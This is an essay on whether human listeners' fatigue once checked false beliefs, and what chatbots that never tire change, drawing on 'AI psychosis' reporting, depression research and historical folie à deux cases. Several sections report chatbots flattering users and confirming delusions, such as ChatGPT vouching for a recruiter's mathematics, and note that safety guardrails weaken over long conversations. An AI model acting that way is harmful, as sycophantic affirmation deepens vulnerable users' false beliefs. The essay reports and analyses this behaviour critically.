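# Listener fatigue as a check on shared delusions, and what tireless chatbots change

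## The claim and the terms it needs

Listener fatigue is the loss of energy, time or interest that leads a person to cut a conversation short or avoid the next one. Every human listener experiences it, but a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken messages in fluent language, does not and will keep answering as long as someone sends it messages. In 2025, journalists and psychiatrists began to describe people who came to hold strange and sometimes dangerous false beliefs over weeks of very long chatbot conversations. Some commentators see chatbots' lack of fatigue as part of the explanation. In their view, friends who got tired of listening used to keep false beliefs from growing, without meaning to, and chatbots have removed that protection.

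Suppose a man thinks he has found a formula that will overturn physics, and at midnight he phones a friend to explain it. She is interested for half an hour. She asks a question he can't answer, and at one o'clock she says she has work in the morning. He may lie awake afterwards, but nobody is encouraging the idea. The next day she thinks about the call and phones his sister. Now suppose he explains the same formula to a chatbot. It replies within seconds, praises the formula heavily, and offers to work out the next step. At four in the morning its replies are still as quick and warm as they were at midnight, and his sister doesn't know about the conversation.

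The friend got tired, but she also asked a hard question and had the sister's number. The claim is hard to judge mainly because it is hard to tell which of these mattered.

### Delusion, shared delusion and reality testing

Psychiatrists use the word "delusion" for something narrower than a mistake. The 2026 review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, which describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Delusion*, adds that the evidence behind such a belief never properly supported it. If a man drops his formula when a physicist shows him the error, he was merely wrong, but if he explains away every physicist's objections, he may be deluded. Psychosis is a broader detachment from reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised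 thinking.

Taken literally, the definition conflicts with the idea that listeners ever kept delusions in check, because if no evidence can change a delusion, a friend's doubts won't either. But Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, in *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*, describe delusions as lying along a continuum of conviction. A person who half believes an idea may still let it go, while complete conviction may be practically impossible to challenge. So if listeners protect anyone, they probably do it early, before the belief becomes fixed.

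Sometimes a listener adopts the belief instead. In shared psychotic disorder, which older textbooks call *folie à deux*, a delusion passes from one person (the primary) to someone close to them (the secondary).

Reality testing means checking a belief against evidence, or against the judgement of people who do not depend on it. In Galaxy Brain's *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (2025), Hill, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, described a Toronto recruiter whose friends also believed in his ChatGPT-assisted mathematics because ChatGPT had vouched for it. Although he had several human listeners, their agreement provided very little reality testing.

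Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it. It comes partly from training on the answers people like.

### "AI psychosis" is a press term

Newspapers and social media call these episodes "AI psychosis", a phrase that appears in no diagnostic manual. A *Washington Post* report from August 2025, which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), called it an informal label and grouped it with "brain rot" and "doomscrolling". Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told the *Post* that the label nevertheless described a real and worrying pattern, in which chatbots reinforced messianic, grandiose, religious or romantic delusions.

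Many specialists dislike the term "AI psychosis". James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told *Wired* that "psychosis is a misnomer" and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better. O'Toole (2025) relayed his remark to a linguists' mailing list in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. A 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, gives MacCabe some support. The patient had delusions and disrupted sleep but no hallucinations, which is consistent with the cases in the press, according to the report. Jutla and colleagues object that some of the best-known cases, including a teenager's suicide, involved mood symptoms rather than psychosis, and that the label draws attention away from whatever vulnerability the person already had. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) criticises the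 term on conceptual grounds.

Even so, the term "AI psychosis" has remained in use. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (October 2026) used it to report a study of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which found the condition rare overall and most common among people in a first episode of psychosis. Hill avoids the phrase and speaks of "delusional spirals". That name is more useful here because it describes a process in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together over a run of conversations.

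The idea is older than the label. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, tried ChatGPT soon after its release and had what he later called a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He published the warning as an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. There were no verified cases then, so he invented examples: a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, and another who has devised a plan to save the planet with its help. According to Dolan's summary of the argument in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine produces cognitive dissonance. This might set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the machine confirms far-fetched ideas.

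As Dolan reports it, that worry is about strangeness and agreement, not endurance. Long sessions came up later, when users and relatives began writing to Østergaard about marathon chats in which odd ideas had become convictions. He told his university that he was "quite certain" chatbot use can cause delusions, but added that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it.

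### Why another reply costs a chatbot nothing

A large language model, the system inside a chatbot, learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to predict which words are likely to come next, according to an account for patients by UCSF (2026). As Jutla and colleagues describe it, training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The model computes how the tokens relate to one another and learns to continue a sequence. Further training uses human feedback to push it towards answers that people find helpful. When a user sends a message, the model receives it along with earlier messages from the same conversation and produces a likely continuation.

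The user's own claims therefore become part of the text that the model continues when it writes its next reply. If the man with the formula wrote at midnight that the formula works, that claim is still part of the text at one o'clock.

Nothing in the procedure wears out. The company pays for chips and electricity, and may ration use for that reason, but this expense does not make the chatbot's three-hundredth reply shorter or cooler than its third. Tirelessness here means the ability to keep replying at any hour and at any length without being worn down. Long conversations do change a chatbot's output, though hardly toward withdrawal. In Galaxy Brain, Hill said that safety guardrails tend to degrade as a conversation goes on. The chatbot may therefore become easier to lead at an hour when a human friend would be harder to keep on the line.

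A conversation between two people lasts until one of them wants to stop. If the believer would stop after time *B* and the listener after time *L*, it lasts for min(*B*, *L*). With a chatbot, *L* is practically infinite, so the conversation lasts for *B*. This changes nothing for believers who would have stopped before a human listener. The whole effect falls on people with an unusually large *B*, including those who are sleepless, manic, lonely or already gripped by an idea. Tirelessness could therefore be harmless to nearly everyone and still matter a good deal to a few. Very long chats are also hard to interpret as evidence, because they may be as much a sign that a person was already in trouble as a cause of the trouble.

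### What a human listener does

"Fatigue" is a loose word for what the friend on the phone supplied. At least six things can stand between a believer and a growing false belief when the listener is human:

1. Limited energy. Attention and patience run down in the course of an evening.
2. Interruption by sleep and work. The listener has to be somewhere at eight, whatever the state of the discovery.
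3. Boredom. By the fifth telling the listener has lost interest, and changes the subject or stops picking up.
4. Disagreement from independent judgement. The listener knows things that the believer did not supply, and thinks the belief is wrong.
5. Contact with other people. A listener belongs to a family, a workplace or a circle of friends, and through them the believer meets opinions from outside the conversation.
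6. Alarm. The listener becomes frightened for the believer and fetches a relative or a doctor.

Only the first three are fatigue, even in a broad sense, and they don't depend on whether the belief is true. The friend with an early start would have hung up even if the believer were right. Fatigue can stop a conversation but can't correct anything in it, so any good it does must come from what happens afterward, such as a night's sleep or lunch with someone who has never heard of the formula. Disagreement and alarm do respond to what the believer says, but they take effort. A worn-out friend may well nod along to get off the phone, in which case fatigue has prevented the response most likely to help.

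David Cooper, who directs the nonprofit Therapists in Tech, told the *Post* that conversations with real people can act like a "circuit breaker" for delusional thinking. But his advice to families doesn't support the fatigue idea, because it requires a listener with more stamina than usual. He wants them to be present, avoid confrontation, show that they understand the person's thinking, and only then gently point out where the belief departs from reality.

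Of the first three, interruption by sleep has the strongest independent support. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) named conversations of thousands of messages as a risk factor, and observed that people in the reported cases were often staying up all night and cutting themselves off socially, which is bad for anyone's mental health with or without a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* links constant availability to disturbed sleep, which it lists among the risk factors for psychosis. However, six of the seven articles it gathered on AI psychosis were conceptual, so this route to psychosis is plausible but still mostly unmeasured.

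### Who has made the claim, and in what words

Hill's wording comes closest to the claim. On *The Atlantic*'s podcast in December 2025, the host, Charlie Warzel, asked her whether anyone was having good experiences using chatbots for mental health support. She said that therapists saw some value in them as a kind of interactive journal, and mentioned a study in which people rated ChatGPT's responses as more empathetic than those of crisis-line workers. She then described an advantage of chatbots: "It doesn't tire of you like a human would." A list of quotations published with one transcript joins this sentence to "fancy word calculator", a phrase she used a little later, which makes it read as a warning.

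She then warned about people who get sucked in, drop their human ties and trust the machine too much. She explained the delusions themselves mainly by flattery, comparing chatbot users to celebrities and billionaires whose entourage calls every idea brilliant. The comparison is good, and it counts somewhat against fatigue as the explanation, because human yes-men sleep and get bored like anyone else, yet by Hill's account their employers can still become quite eccentric.

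Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University, emphasizes the fourth item in the list. In an email to Live Science for its *Diagnostic dilemma* about a woman who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, he wrote that a chatbot has "no epistemic independence" from its user. It has no independent grasp of reality and returns the user's ideas, often in an "amplified or elaborated" form, so that "you are essentially chatting with yourself". For the same reason, he and his colleagues are lukewarm about calling the phenomenon a technological *folie à deux*, which requires two people. They find Narcissus at his pool a better image.

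If Jutla is right, a chatbot that got tired would still be a bad companion for someone with a false belief, though its effect would be slower. The Toronto case fits his emphasis better than it fits fatigue, though not perfectly. The recruiter stopped believing when he described the whole affair to a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that his belief was true close to zero. Gemini is as tireless as ChatGPT, but it is also just as much a statistical model, so the kind of independence Jutla has in mind can't have made the difference. Perhaps it was enough that Gemini's input did not contain the 3,000 pages of earlier conversation.

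Other writers treat endurance and agreement together. Charlotte Blease, who has written a book on AI in medicine, told Distraction Magazine that AI is dangerous "because it never leaves the room", and asked readers to imagine a friend who "never sleeps, never disagrees, and never gets distracted". The first and third of those traits concern fatigue, while the second concerns agreement. She added that such a friend steadies some people and destabilises others. In the same article, the Stanford psychiatrist Akanksha Dadlani named "the absence of human checkpoints" as the main problem, which is closer to alarm than to fatigue. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, list "persistent accessibility", continuous feedback and the mirroring of emotion as three features that set chatbots apart from earlier technologies, and say that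 they are not making a causal claim. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism in which the user's vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to state falsehoods.

The claim is widely repeated, but hardly anyone has stated it in a form that could turn out false. Doing so requires asking three questions. Did the fatigue of human listeners ever check false beliefs, or did their disagreement and alarm do so while fatigue merely occurred at the same time? Does a chatbot's lack of fatigue harm users, or would an equally tireless chatbot that disagreed with them be safe? Would a session limit, a cap on the length of a conversation, restore the check, given that it can end the night's conversation but can't alert the user's family?

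## How human listeners tire, and whether that corrects anyone

No known study measures how firmly a person holds a delusion before and after a listener tires of hearing about it. The idea that fatigue used to keep false beliefs in check is therefore an inference, mostly from research on depression. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what happens when one person keeps bringing another the same worry. Listeners do tire, and some leave, but before leaving they often say things they don't believe, and the speaker still has the worry afterwards.

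### What listeners do with a depressed caller

The classic account is James Coyne's *Toward an Interactional Description of Depression* (1985), which first appeared in a psychiatric journal in 1976. Coyne, an American psychologist, thought the support around depressed people deteriorated. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that depressed people had support available but couldn't take it in.

In Coyne's account, a man who has lost his job or his marriage shows distress, and the people around him reassure him. He can't tell whether they mean it or are only saying it because he pressed them, so he asks again. The repetition irritates them, but he is plainly suffering and they feel too guilty to show annoyance. They keep saying kind things in a less and less kind voice, and he notices, which gives him good reason to doubt them. Eventually people with a decent excuse see less of him, and those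 who stay learn that a little reassurance quiets him. By then, Coyne argued, much of what looks like distorted thinking is a fair description of the man's situation, because people really are humouring him and deny it if he asks.

Coyne was testing part of this with twenty-minute telephone calls. Volunteers who didn't know the study's purpose talked to depressed outpatients, outpatients who weren't depressed, or people who weren't patients. In the preliminary results, volunteers who had talked to a depressed patient were more depressed, anxious and hostile afterward, and more likely to turn down another conversation. They mostly hid this during the call. They gave unrealistic reassurance and useless advice, and their hostility showed only in odd remarks. One volunteer cheerfully assured a patient with many problems that "you'll have lots of opportunity to grow in the future".

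Twenty minutes is too short to exhaust anybody, so the volunteers' reluctance to do it again is fatigue only in the sense of lost interest. But another study found a similar mismatch between what listeners felt and what they said. In *Verbal and nonverbal responses to depressive symptomatology*, Shank had people talk to a confederate who acted either depressed or not. The "depressed" actors got fewer friendly nonverbal signals, yet they heard more supportive statements as the conversation continued. Their partners also fidgeted more over time, while the partners of the other actors fidgeted less. The listeners were becoming more encouraging and more uncomfortable at the same time. An overview of this research, *Interpersonal and Social Approaches*, reports that the nonverbal changes appear within three minutes.

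It is less clear how much of this applies to someone who believes he has made a grand discovery, such as overturning physics. He may be pleasant to listen to, at least the first time, so his friends may take longer to tire than Coyne's volunteers did with depressed callers, who are hard company from the start.

### Reassurance seeking and rejection

Psychologists after Coyne focused on the habit of asking the same question over and over, which they call excessive reassurance seeking. The University of Maine's *A New Study Finds the Warning Signs of Depression in Young Romance* gives the typical example: "Do you really care about me?"

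Starr and Davila pooled 38 studies with 6,973 participants in *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008). They found a correlation of .32 between reassurance seeking and depression measured at the same time. This is a moderate relationship, with one measure accounting for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The results on rejection were marginally stronger in romantic relationships than in others. They concluded that the evidence supported the theory "with several important caveats".

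*A prospective test of an integrative interpersonal theory of depression*, a study of college roommates by Thomas Joiner and Gerald Metalsky, shows some of those caveats. Students and their same-sex roommates rated each other twice, three weeks apart. Roommates grew more rejecting only towards men who were depressed, asked for a lot of reassurance and also went looking for criticism. They did not grow more rejecting towards depressed women with the same habits, and anxious symptoms did not lead to rejection. In a later set of six studies, *Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, Joiner and Metalsky found that among people with clinical diagnoses, excessive reassurance seeking was specific to depression.

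If the pattern is specific to depression, it is risky to assume that a person convinced of a conspiracy will drive people off in the same way. The withdrawal these researchers measured also makes the speaker worse, according to their theory, because it gives a man who fears that nobody likes him evidence for that fear. A persecutory belief probably works similarly, since people who avoid you and lower their voices when you come in do look like plotters. The physics formula is different, because a friend going home early has no bearing on whether it is right. So the content of a belief may determine whether a listener's departure weakens it, strengthens it or has no effect.

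### Why listening is hard work

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, tested whether people avoid sharing others' feelings simply because it takes effort. Online participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards, each of which led to a photograph of a person. For one deck, they had to try to feel what the person was feeling and write about it, while for the other they stayed detached and described outward features such as age and sex. A timer kept them from rushing through the easier task.

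Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck about 36 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference. They avoided happy faces as much as unhappy ones, so they weren't just avoiding other people's misery. The odds of choosing empathy also fell by about 2 percent with each further trial, which compounds to a drop of more than half over forty trials.

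In two of the experiments, Cameron and colleagues gave participants feedback on their skill at empathy. People who were told that they were better at it than 95 percent of others stopped avoiding it, choosing the empathy deck 48 and 51 percent of the time. People who were told that they were about average chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time.

This last result may matter more for delusions than the gradual decline does. People who argue against a fixed belief keep finding that they are bad at it. If feeling ineffective discourages them, listeners will give up soonest on the believers who are hardest to persuade, who are also the ones a check on delusions would most need to reach. Something similar happens in politics. Students interviewed for *When Politics Gets Personal* described dropping out of arguments once they seemed futile, and one said he became "done with the argument". They often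 left with a shrug or a look and said nothing more on the subject.

How people respond to photographs of strangers is a poor guide to how they respond to a brother on the phone, though. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that empathy with relatives may be rewarding enough to seek out, and in Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*, Daryl Cameron suggested that compassion may feel easier towards one's own family. The people who know the believer best may therefore keep listening longest.

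### Listeners who want to leave often stay

In *Do conversations end when people want them to?* (2021), Mastroianni, Gilbert and Wilson studied 932 conversations. They asked 806 people online about their most recent conversation, which was usually with a spouse, relative or friend. They also brought pairs of strangers into a laboratory and told them to talk for as long as they liked, from one to 45 minutes.

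Mastroianni later described the study in Experimental History's *Do conversations end when people want them to?* Of 183 pairs in the lab, 57 were still talking when the researchers came to stop them. Only 30 percent of the other conversations ended when at least one person wanted them to. People's guesses about when their partner wanted to leave were off by nine minutes on average. Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021) reports that in about 46 percent of conversations both people had wanted to stop earlier, and in 10 percent both had wanted to go on. The researchers attributed this to people hiding their wish to leave because showing it seems rude. Mastroianni complains that journalists treated the study as proof that conversations drag on, when about a third of the participants had wanted to talk longer.

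These results don't fit the simple rule that a conversation lasts for min(*B*, *L*), the shorter of the believer's limit and the listener's. A somewhat better rule is min(*B*, *L* + *p*), where *p* is how long the listener stays out of politeness after she has had enough. Neither rule explains the pairs who broke off while both wanted more. During *p*, the listener is still there but has stopped making an effort.

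Nobody in the laboratory was explaining a delusion or had to leave for other commitments. In ordinary life, work and sleep end many conversations that politeness would have prolonged, and they may do so more dependably than the listener's own wish to stop.

### Friends and relatives who keep going

Some friends don't stop talking about their problems soon enough. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described co-rumination, in which friends repeatedly discuss the same personal problems instead of acting on them. Friends who do this tend to feel closer to each other but also more depressed.

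Co-rumination suggests that human company doesn't always limit itself. Both friends have ordinary patience and work or school in the morning, but they keep talking, presumably because the closeness is worth the effort. In this respect, co-rumination seems to be the opposite of reassurance seeking, which was associated with poorer relationships among the young couples in the University of Maine research. Perhaps this is because co-ruminating friends take turns supporting each other, while a reassurance seeker gives no support in return. Either way, two people can keep discussing a shared problem long after the discussion has stopped helping them. The research concerns low mood, so it can't show that friends talk each other into false beliefs, although partners who come to share a delusion may be an extreme case of something similar.

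Relatives of people with psychosis may keep listening because they live in the same house. Researchers call the strain on these relatives carer burden, and usually measure it by asking carers about their own lives, such as how much they worry and what they have had to give up. A high score can show that a mother is worn out, but not whether her son's belief weakened when she was too tired to discuss it.

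Living together doesn't guarantee conversation. Coyne cites a 1971 attempt to treat depression within a family. Before treatment began, the relatives turned down chances to talk to the depressed member, and he had to start every exchange himself.

### Ending the talk, nodding along and walking away

A tired listener may end the conversation, stay and nod, or gradually drop out of the speaker's life. Only ending the conversation is a check on the belief.

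Listener fatigue could work as a check because every retelling is a chance to add a detail, fill a gap and hear oneself sound sure. When the friend in the earlier example hangs up at one in the morning, the man with the formula loses that chance and may fall asleep. But he can also rehearse alone or ring somebody else. In *Understanding Paranoia*, May and Kelly (1992) describe a Scottish schoolteacher, whom they call Ms. Tennant, who believed for some thirty years that conspirators were monitoring her thoughts. When her doctors got nowhere with her, she took her case to her minister, her lawyer, her member of Parliament, union officers, the Citizens Advice Bureau, the Ombudsman and the Home Secretary, among others. They all received her politely. Each had limited time for her, but there was always another office to try. Fatigue probably helps most late at night, when there are few other people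 to ring.

Researchers could test fairly directly whether listener fatigue checks delusions by asking people with delusional ideas to rate their conviction every night and note how long they had talked about the idea and why the conversation ended. If fatigue is a check, conviction should be lower after conversations that stopped for an unrelated reason, such as the listener's early shift, than after conversations that went on longer.

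Nodding along works against the believer because it sounds like agreement. Coyne's volunteers and Shank's fidgeting listeners offered support they didn't feel. Coyne describes an extreme case, in which a student therapist gave a client far too much agreement and then withdrew it entirely. For weeks, the therapist answered the client's complaints of worthlessness with assurances of love. When the client proposed that they spend the night together, the therapist panicked and ended the treatment.

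Even listeners who aren't tired can fail to check what they hear. In an experiment by Bruno Galantucci, Benjamin Langstein and a colleague, a confederate chatted face to face with thirty people and, eight minutes in, said "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". People often failed to notice. Strong feeling also seems to reduce questioning. Rimé and Zech (2001), in *The Social Sharing of Emotion*, report that friends and family ask questions and offer opinions when someone describes a mildly emotional event, but talk much less and respond more without words when the event was severe. That response is kind and probably right after a bereavement, but it is less useful when the person is upset about something that never happened.

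Some listeners stay away for good. The sociologist Edwin Lemert studied how this happens to people with paranoia in 1962, and Coyne built on his work, as did May and Kelly. Lemert found that people usually respond to paranoia by avoiding the person. Information stops reaching him, those he still meets hide what they think, and he can no longer get the reactions he needs to correct his mistakes. Coyne thought that depression could end the same way, and that someone who had lost all connection to others might "drift into delusions". If Lemert and Coyne are right, listener fatigue sometimes contributes to delusions.

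Research on disasters gives this some indirect support. Pennebaker and Harber (1993) drew on surveys of San Francisco residents after the Loma Prieta earthquake. In *A Social Stage Model of Collective Coping*, they argue that people who can't talk about an upheaval but keep thinking about it are at greater risk of psychological and health problems. The comparison is limited because an earthquake is real and talking about it doesn't make it bigger, whereas talking about a delusion can make it grow.

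Ms. Tennant's history shows the damage in more detail, though it is a single case that May and Kelly reconstructed mostly from her own account. She avoided the staff room, which made her seem stranger to her colleagues. Her parents were in their seventies when her symptoms became impossible to ignore, and they were too old and bewildered to help much. She eventually believed her father was one of the conspirators' agents. By 1978 both parents were dead, she had dropped her last friends, and she was living in one room with the curtains drawn.

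In hospital, where she got a lot of attention, she showed few paranoid symptoms. Medication may partly explain this, since she had agreed to take it before she was admitted. But less than a week after her discharge, she sent the Home Secretary a highly paranoid letter. By then her ward sister, her psychiatrist and the sociologist studying her had all unintentionally given her the impression that they had lost interest. David May did keep listening. He met her weekly for six years and then monthly, for more than 300 hours in all, and she still believed in the conspiracy when he and Kelly published their paper.

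## Shared psychotic disorder: when the partner does not withdraw

David May listened to Ms. Tennant at length but never came to believe in her conspiracy. But he could go home after each meeting, and he had colleagues who thought she was ill. Some people listen to a delusion for years while living with the person who holds it and hardly talking to anyone else, and a few of them end up believing it. Psychiatrists have described such pairs since the nineteenth century, and their reports are probably the best record of what happens when a human listener does not withdraw.

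### Lasègue and Falret on the worn-out partner

In 1877, the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret set out the classic account of *folie à deux*, which sought to explain how a sane person could adopt an insane person's idea. Costa Pereira (2006), in *A loucura como fenômeno transindividual*, quotes their answer in Portuguese translation. One partner must be active and ill, and the other receptive, less intelligent, and more docile than independent. The two must live in constant contact. The receptive partner must also have something to gain from believing, because they thought a delusion has to promise something the listener already dreamed of. Lasègue and Falret compared this to fraud, which works only on someone who is tempted by the money.

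Bhutani and Huremovic (2021), in *Folie a Deux*, summarise the last condition more broadly, saying that the delusion has to be fairly plausible and touch on common experience, hopes and anxieties. This version fits the cases better, because most shared delusions are about persecution, and it is hard to see what a wife gains from believing that the neighbours want to kill her. Pronier, a Swiss asylum doctor, made this objection to the comparison with fraud in his thesis, *Étude sur la contagion de la folie* (1892), where he wrote that people are as quick to believe what they fear as what they want.

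According to *Crime and Folie À Deux* (1956), a British review, Lasègue and Falret thought that the receptive partner often accepted the delusion only after a "fruitless and exhausting struggle" to restore the other's sanity. The review quotes their remark that "the indifferent escape both this useless travail and its consequences".

That is an early suggestion that losing interest protects a listener. But Lasègue and Falret were talking about the listener's own sanity, and the remark leaves open whether being ignored helped the patient. In their account, the people who came to share the delusion had also worn themselves out trying to help, while those who escaped had never tried very hard. So boredom and exhaustion, both forms of listener fatigue, seem to have had opposite effects.

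### How relatives gave in

Pronier studied 104 cases, a hundred from French and German publications and four new ones. In his account, relatives tend to take a delusion for a mistake and try to argue the patient out of it. Because he has to answer them, the patient puts vague suspicions into words, and the suspicions harden into accusations. When argument fails, the relatives try affection, reminding him of old times and begging him to stop, and he begins to dislike them. They try again the next day and fail again. They sleep badly and come to feel weaker than the patient, who responds to neither argument nor affection. Pronier thought this feeling of inferiority finally opened them to the belief. Some held out for two or three days and others for months.

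In one of his examples, Pauline nursed her younger sister, Léontine, who heard insults and felt strange sensations at night. Pauline reasoned that nobody had cause to hate two kind women with neither money nor fame. Léontine answered with what she had heard and felt, and they had this argument every day. Léontine also believed that an old painting in their drawing room was worth 200,000 francs. One night she described footsteps in the room and said that somebody might be stealing it. Pauline thought she heard them too, and she eventually came to share her sister's hallucinations and beliefs.

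Pronier lists physical exhaustion, from nursing and sleepless nights, among the causes of a shared delusion, which is nearly the reverse of the fatigue claim. Feeling that they were failing put off Cameron and colleagues' volunteers. Pauline had every reason to feel the same, but she lived with her sister and couldn't easily withdraw.

Disagreement doesn't seem to have worked either. Pauline offered the independent judgement expected of a good listener, but her arguments apparently helped Léontine work her ideas into a system. This interpretation may partly reflect hindsight, since a delusion might become more organised over time whoever is listening.

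Some of Pronier's other examples are weaker evidence. A young man just out of the army developed his sister's symptoms after nursing her for eight days through a mania that followed childbirth. Mental illness ran in their mother's family, and he might have fallen ill from the lost sleep regardless of what his sister said.

### What the believer gets out of it

Once both partners believe the delusion, they influence each other. Pronier noticed that pairs who stay together may drop the points they dispute until they have a single story. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler also thought that both partners worked on the delusion. Costa Pereira reports that, in Bleuler's view, sharing it reassured them that their ideas were legitimate and encouraged them to develop the ideas further.

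Believers also use their partners as witnesses. In another of Pronier's cases, an eye doctor who injected cocaine saw holes in the walls of his room and believed enemies were watching him through them. His servant was also taking cocaine, which he had prescribed. When a colleague tried to reason with him, he called her in, and she pointed out the holes.

Bhutani and Huremovic met a similar pair in a New York hospital. A 47-year-old woman who had come in with a stomach infection refused to leave until security had "secured the perimeter". Her mother, who had been sleeping in the room, stood up and told the psychiatrists they had to believe her. The two then argued in front of the staff about how much it was safe to reveal. The psychiatrists never worked out which of them had started the delusion.

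The primary's side of the relationship matters more for listener fatigue than the relative's acceptance of the delusion. The man with the physics formula corresponds to the primary, and a chatbot that keeps endorsing him corresponds roughly to the eye doctor's servant.

### Four types of shared delusion

Psychiatrists later divided the condition into types according to how the secondary came to believe. Bhutani and Huremovic take their four from a 1942 review by Gralnick:

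- In imposed psychosis, the secondary accepts the primary's delusion without resisting and abandons it after separation.
- In communicated psychosis, the secondary resists for a long time, then adopts the delusion and keeps it even after separation.
- In simultaneous psychosis, both people become deluded at the same time, usually after some trigger.
- In induced psychosis, the secondary already has delusions and takes on new ones from the primary.

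If the communicated type is real, the people who resist a delusion hardest also keep it longest. Perhaps a person who gives in after a long argument is more thoroughly convinced than one who never argued. It is also possible that these secondaries had an illness of their own, which would explain why separation didn't cure them.

The distinctions between the types are uncertain, though. Bhutani and Huremovic equate Lasègue and Falret's description with the imposed type, in which nobody resists, whereas *Crime and Folie À Deux* says the two described a long struggle followed by a good recovery. Pronier thought that imposed and communicated psychosis were usually two stages of one process, in which the relative first believes the patient and later begins to hear the voices too. Bhutani and Huremovic think the distinctions have little clinical significance today. DSM-5 no longer lists shared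 psychotic disorder as a separate diagnosis.

### What two reviews of published cases found

Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, searched for every case published from 1993 to 2005. They found 64 and kept the 42 that gave enough detail and involved only one secondary. They compared these with the 61 cases from 1942 to 1993 that Silveira and Seeman reviewed in 1995.

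| | Silveira and Seeman, 1942–1993 | Arnone and colleagues, 1993–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 61 | 42 |
| Married or common-law couples | 18 | 22 |
| Parent and child | 19 | 8 |
| Siblings | 18 | 11 |
| Friends | 6 | 1 |
| Socially isolated | 53 | 27 |
| Secondaries with a family history of mental illness | 33 | 12 |

In the later set, all but one of the pairs (97.6 percent) belonged to the same nuclear family. More than half were couples, who normally share a household but not a family history of illness, so heredity can't be the whole explanation. Ten of the eleven sibling pairs were sisters, and five were twins.

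Isolation was common in both periods. Arnone and colleagues report it in 64.3 percent of the later set and 84 percent of the earlier one, although the earlier set's 53 out of 61 is 87 percent. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

Their figures for time are harder to use. In the 35 later cases with a figure, the secondary had been exposed to the primary's psychosis for an average of 73 months, or about six years. Exposure ranged from zero to 28 years, with a standard deviation of 86 months, so a few very long cases probably raise the average. They also give an average of only 31 months for the whole length of the pair's association. That can't be right if it means how long the two had known each other, since nearly all were relatives or spouses.

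Even so, many of these people listened for years. They must often have been tired, bored or busy during that time, but this did not stop the delusion from spreading to them.

Many of the secondaries also had other illnesses. In the later set, 12 of the 42 had another diagnosis, most often schizophrenia or depression. For the earlier set, Arnone and colleagues report another condition in 48 secondaries, or 89 percent, but they also list 54 as having a pure shared delusion, which is inconsistent. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with the primary may only have triggered an illness that the secondary would have developed anyway. If so, tiring of the primary sooner would at best have delayed the secondary's illness.

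All these numbers come from published case reports, which are not a representative sample. Each pair got into the reviews because a doctor met them, noticed that both were deluded and thought them interesting enough to write about. The figures leave out isolated couples who never saw a doctor and couples whose shared delusion faded before anyone noticed it.

### What happens when the pair are parted

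Lasègue and Falret held that the secondary, the receptive partner, always recovered if separated from the primary. The advice to separate such pairs was older, and *Crime and Folie À Deux* traces it to 1563. If Lasègue and Falret were right, continued contact with the primary sustains the secondary's delusion.

The best evidence comes from a husband in Pronier's collection. His wife came home from church in tears and told him she had heard someone call her a thief. He was astonished at first, but she kept telling him about the voices, and he listened for them until he heard them himself. Both entered an asylum, and after a few days apart his voices stopped and he began to doubt the whole story. He relapsed on his wife's first visit and was calm again a few days later. His doctors repeated the visit and got the same result. This is close to an experiment, because the same man relapsed both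 times contact resumed and improved each time it stopped. Antipsychotic drugs didn't exist yet, so they can't explain his recovery.

The case of Eugène G., a 70-year-old labourer whom Pronier described from the asylum at Cery, shows the effect of shorter breaks. His wife, Louise, believed that the people downstairs were torturing her, and she warned him that he was next. He was hard of hearing, but she told him to listen carefully, and before long he heard the threats and felt the instruments. This stopped when he was away from her, and his son could talk him round for a while, but he relapsed as soon as he came home. He didn't always get a break even in sleep, because Louise sometimes woke him so that their persecutors couldn't take advantage of it. After the couple entered the asylum in December 1890 and the staff separated them, his hallucinations disappeared at once and he became open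 to reason, but Louise did not change.

Eugène therefore had regular breaks from the delusion while he lived with Louise, and they relieved him but did not cure him. A tired listener usually provides only breaks this short. Separation in an asylum lasts for weeks and also brings new people, regular meals and undisturbed nights, any of which might help.

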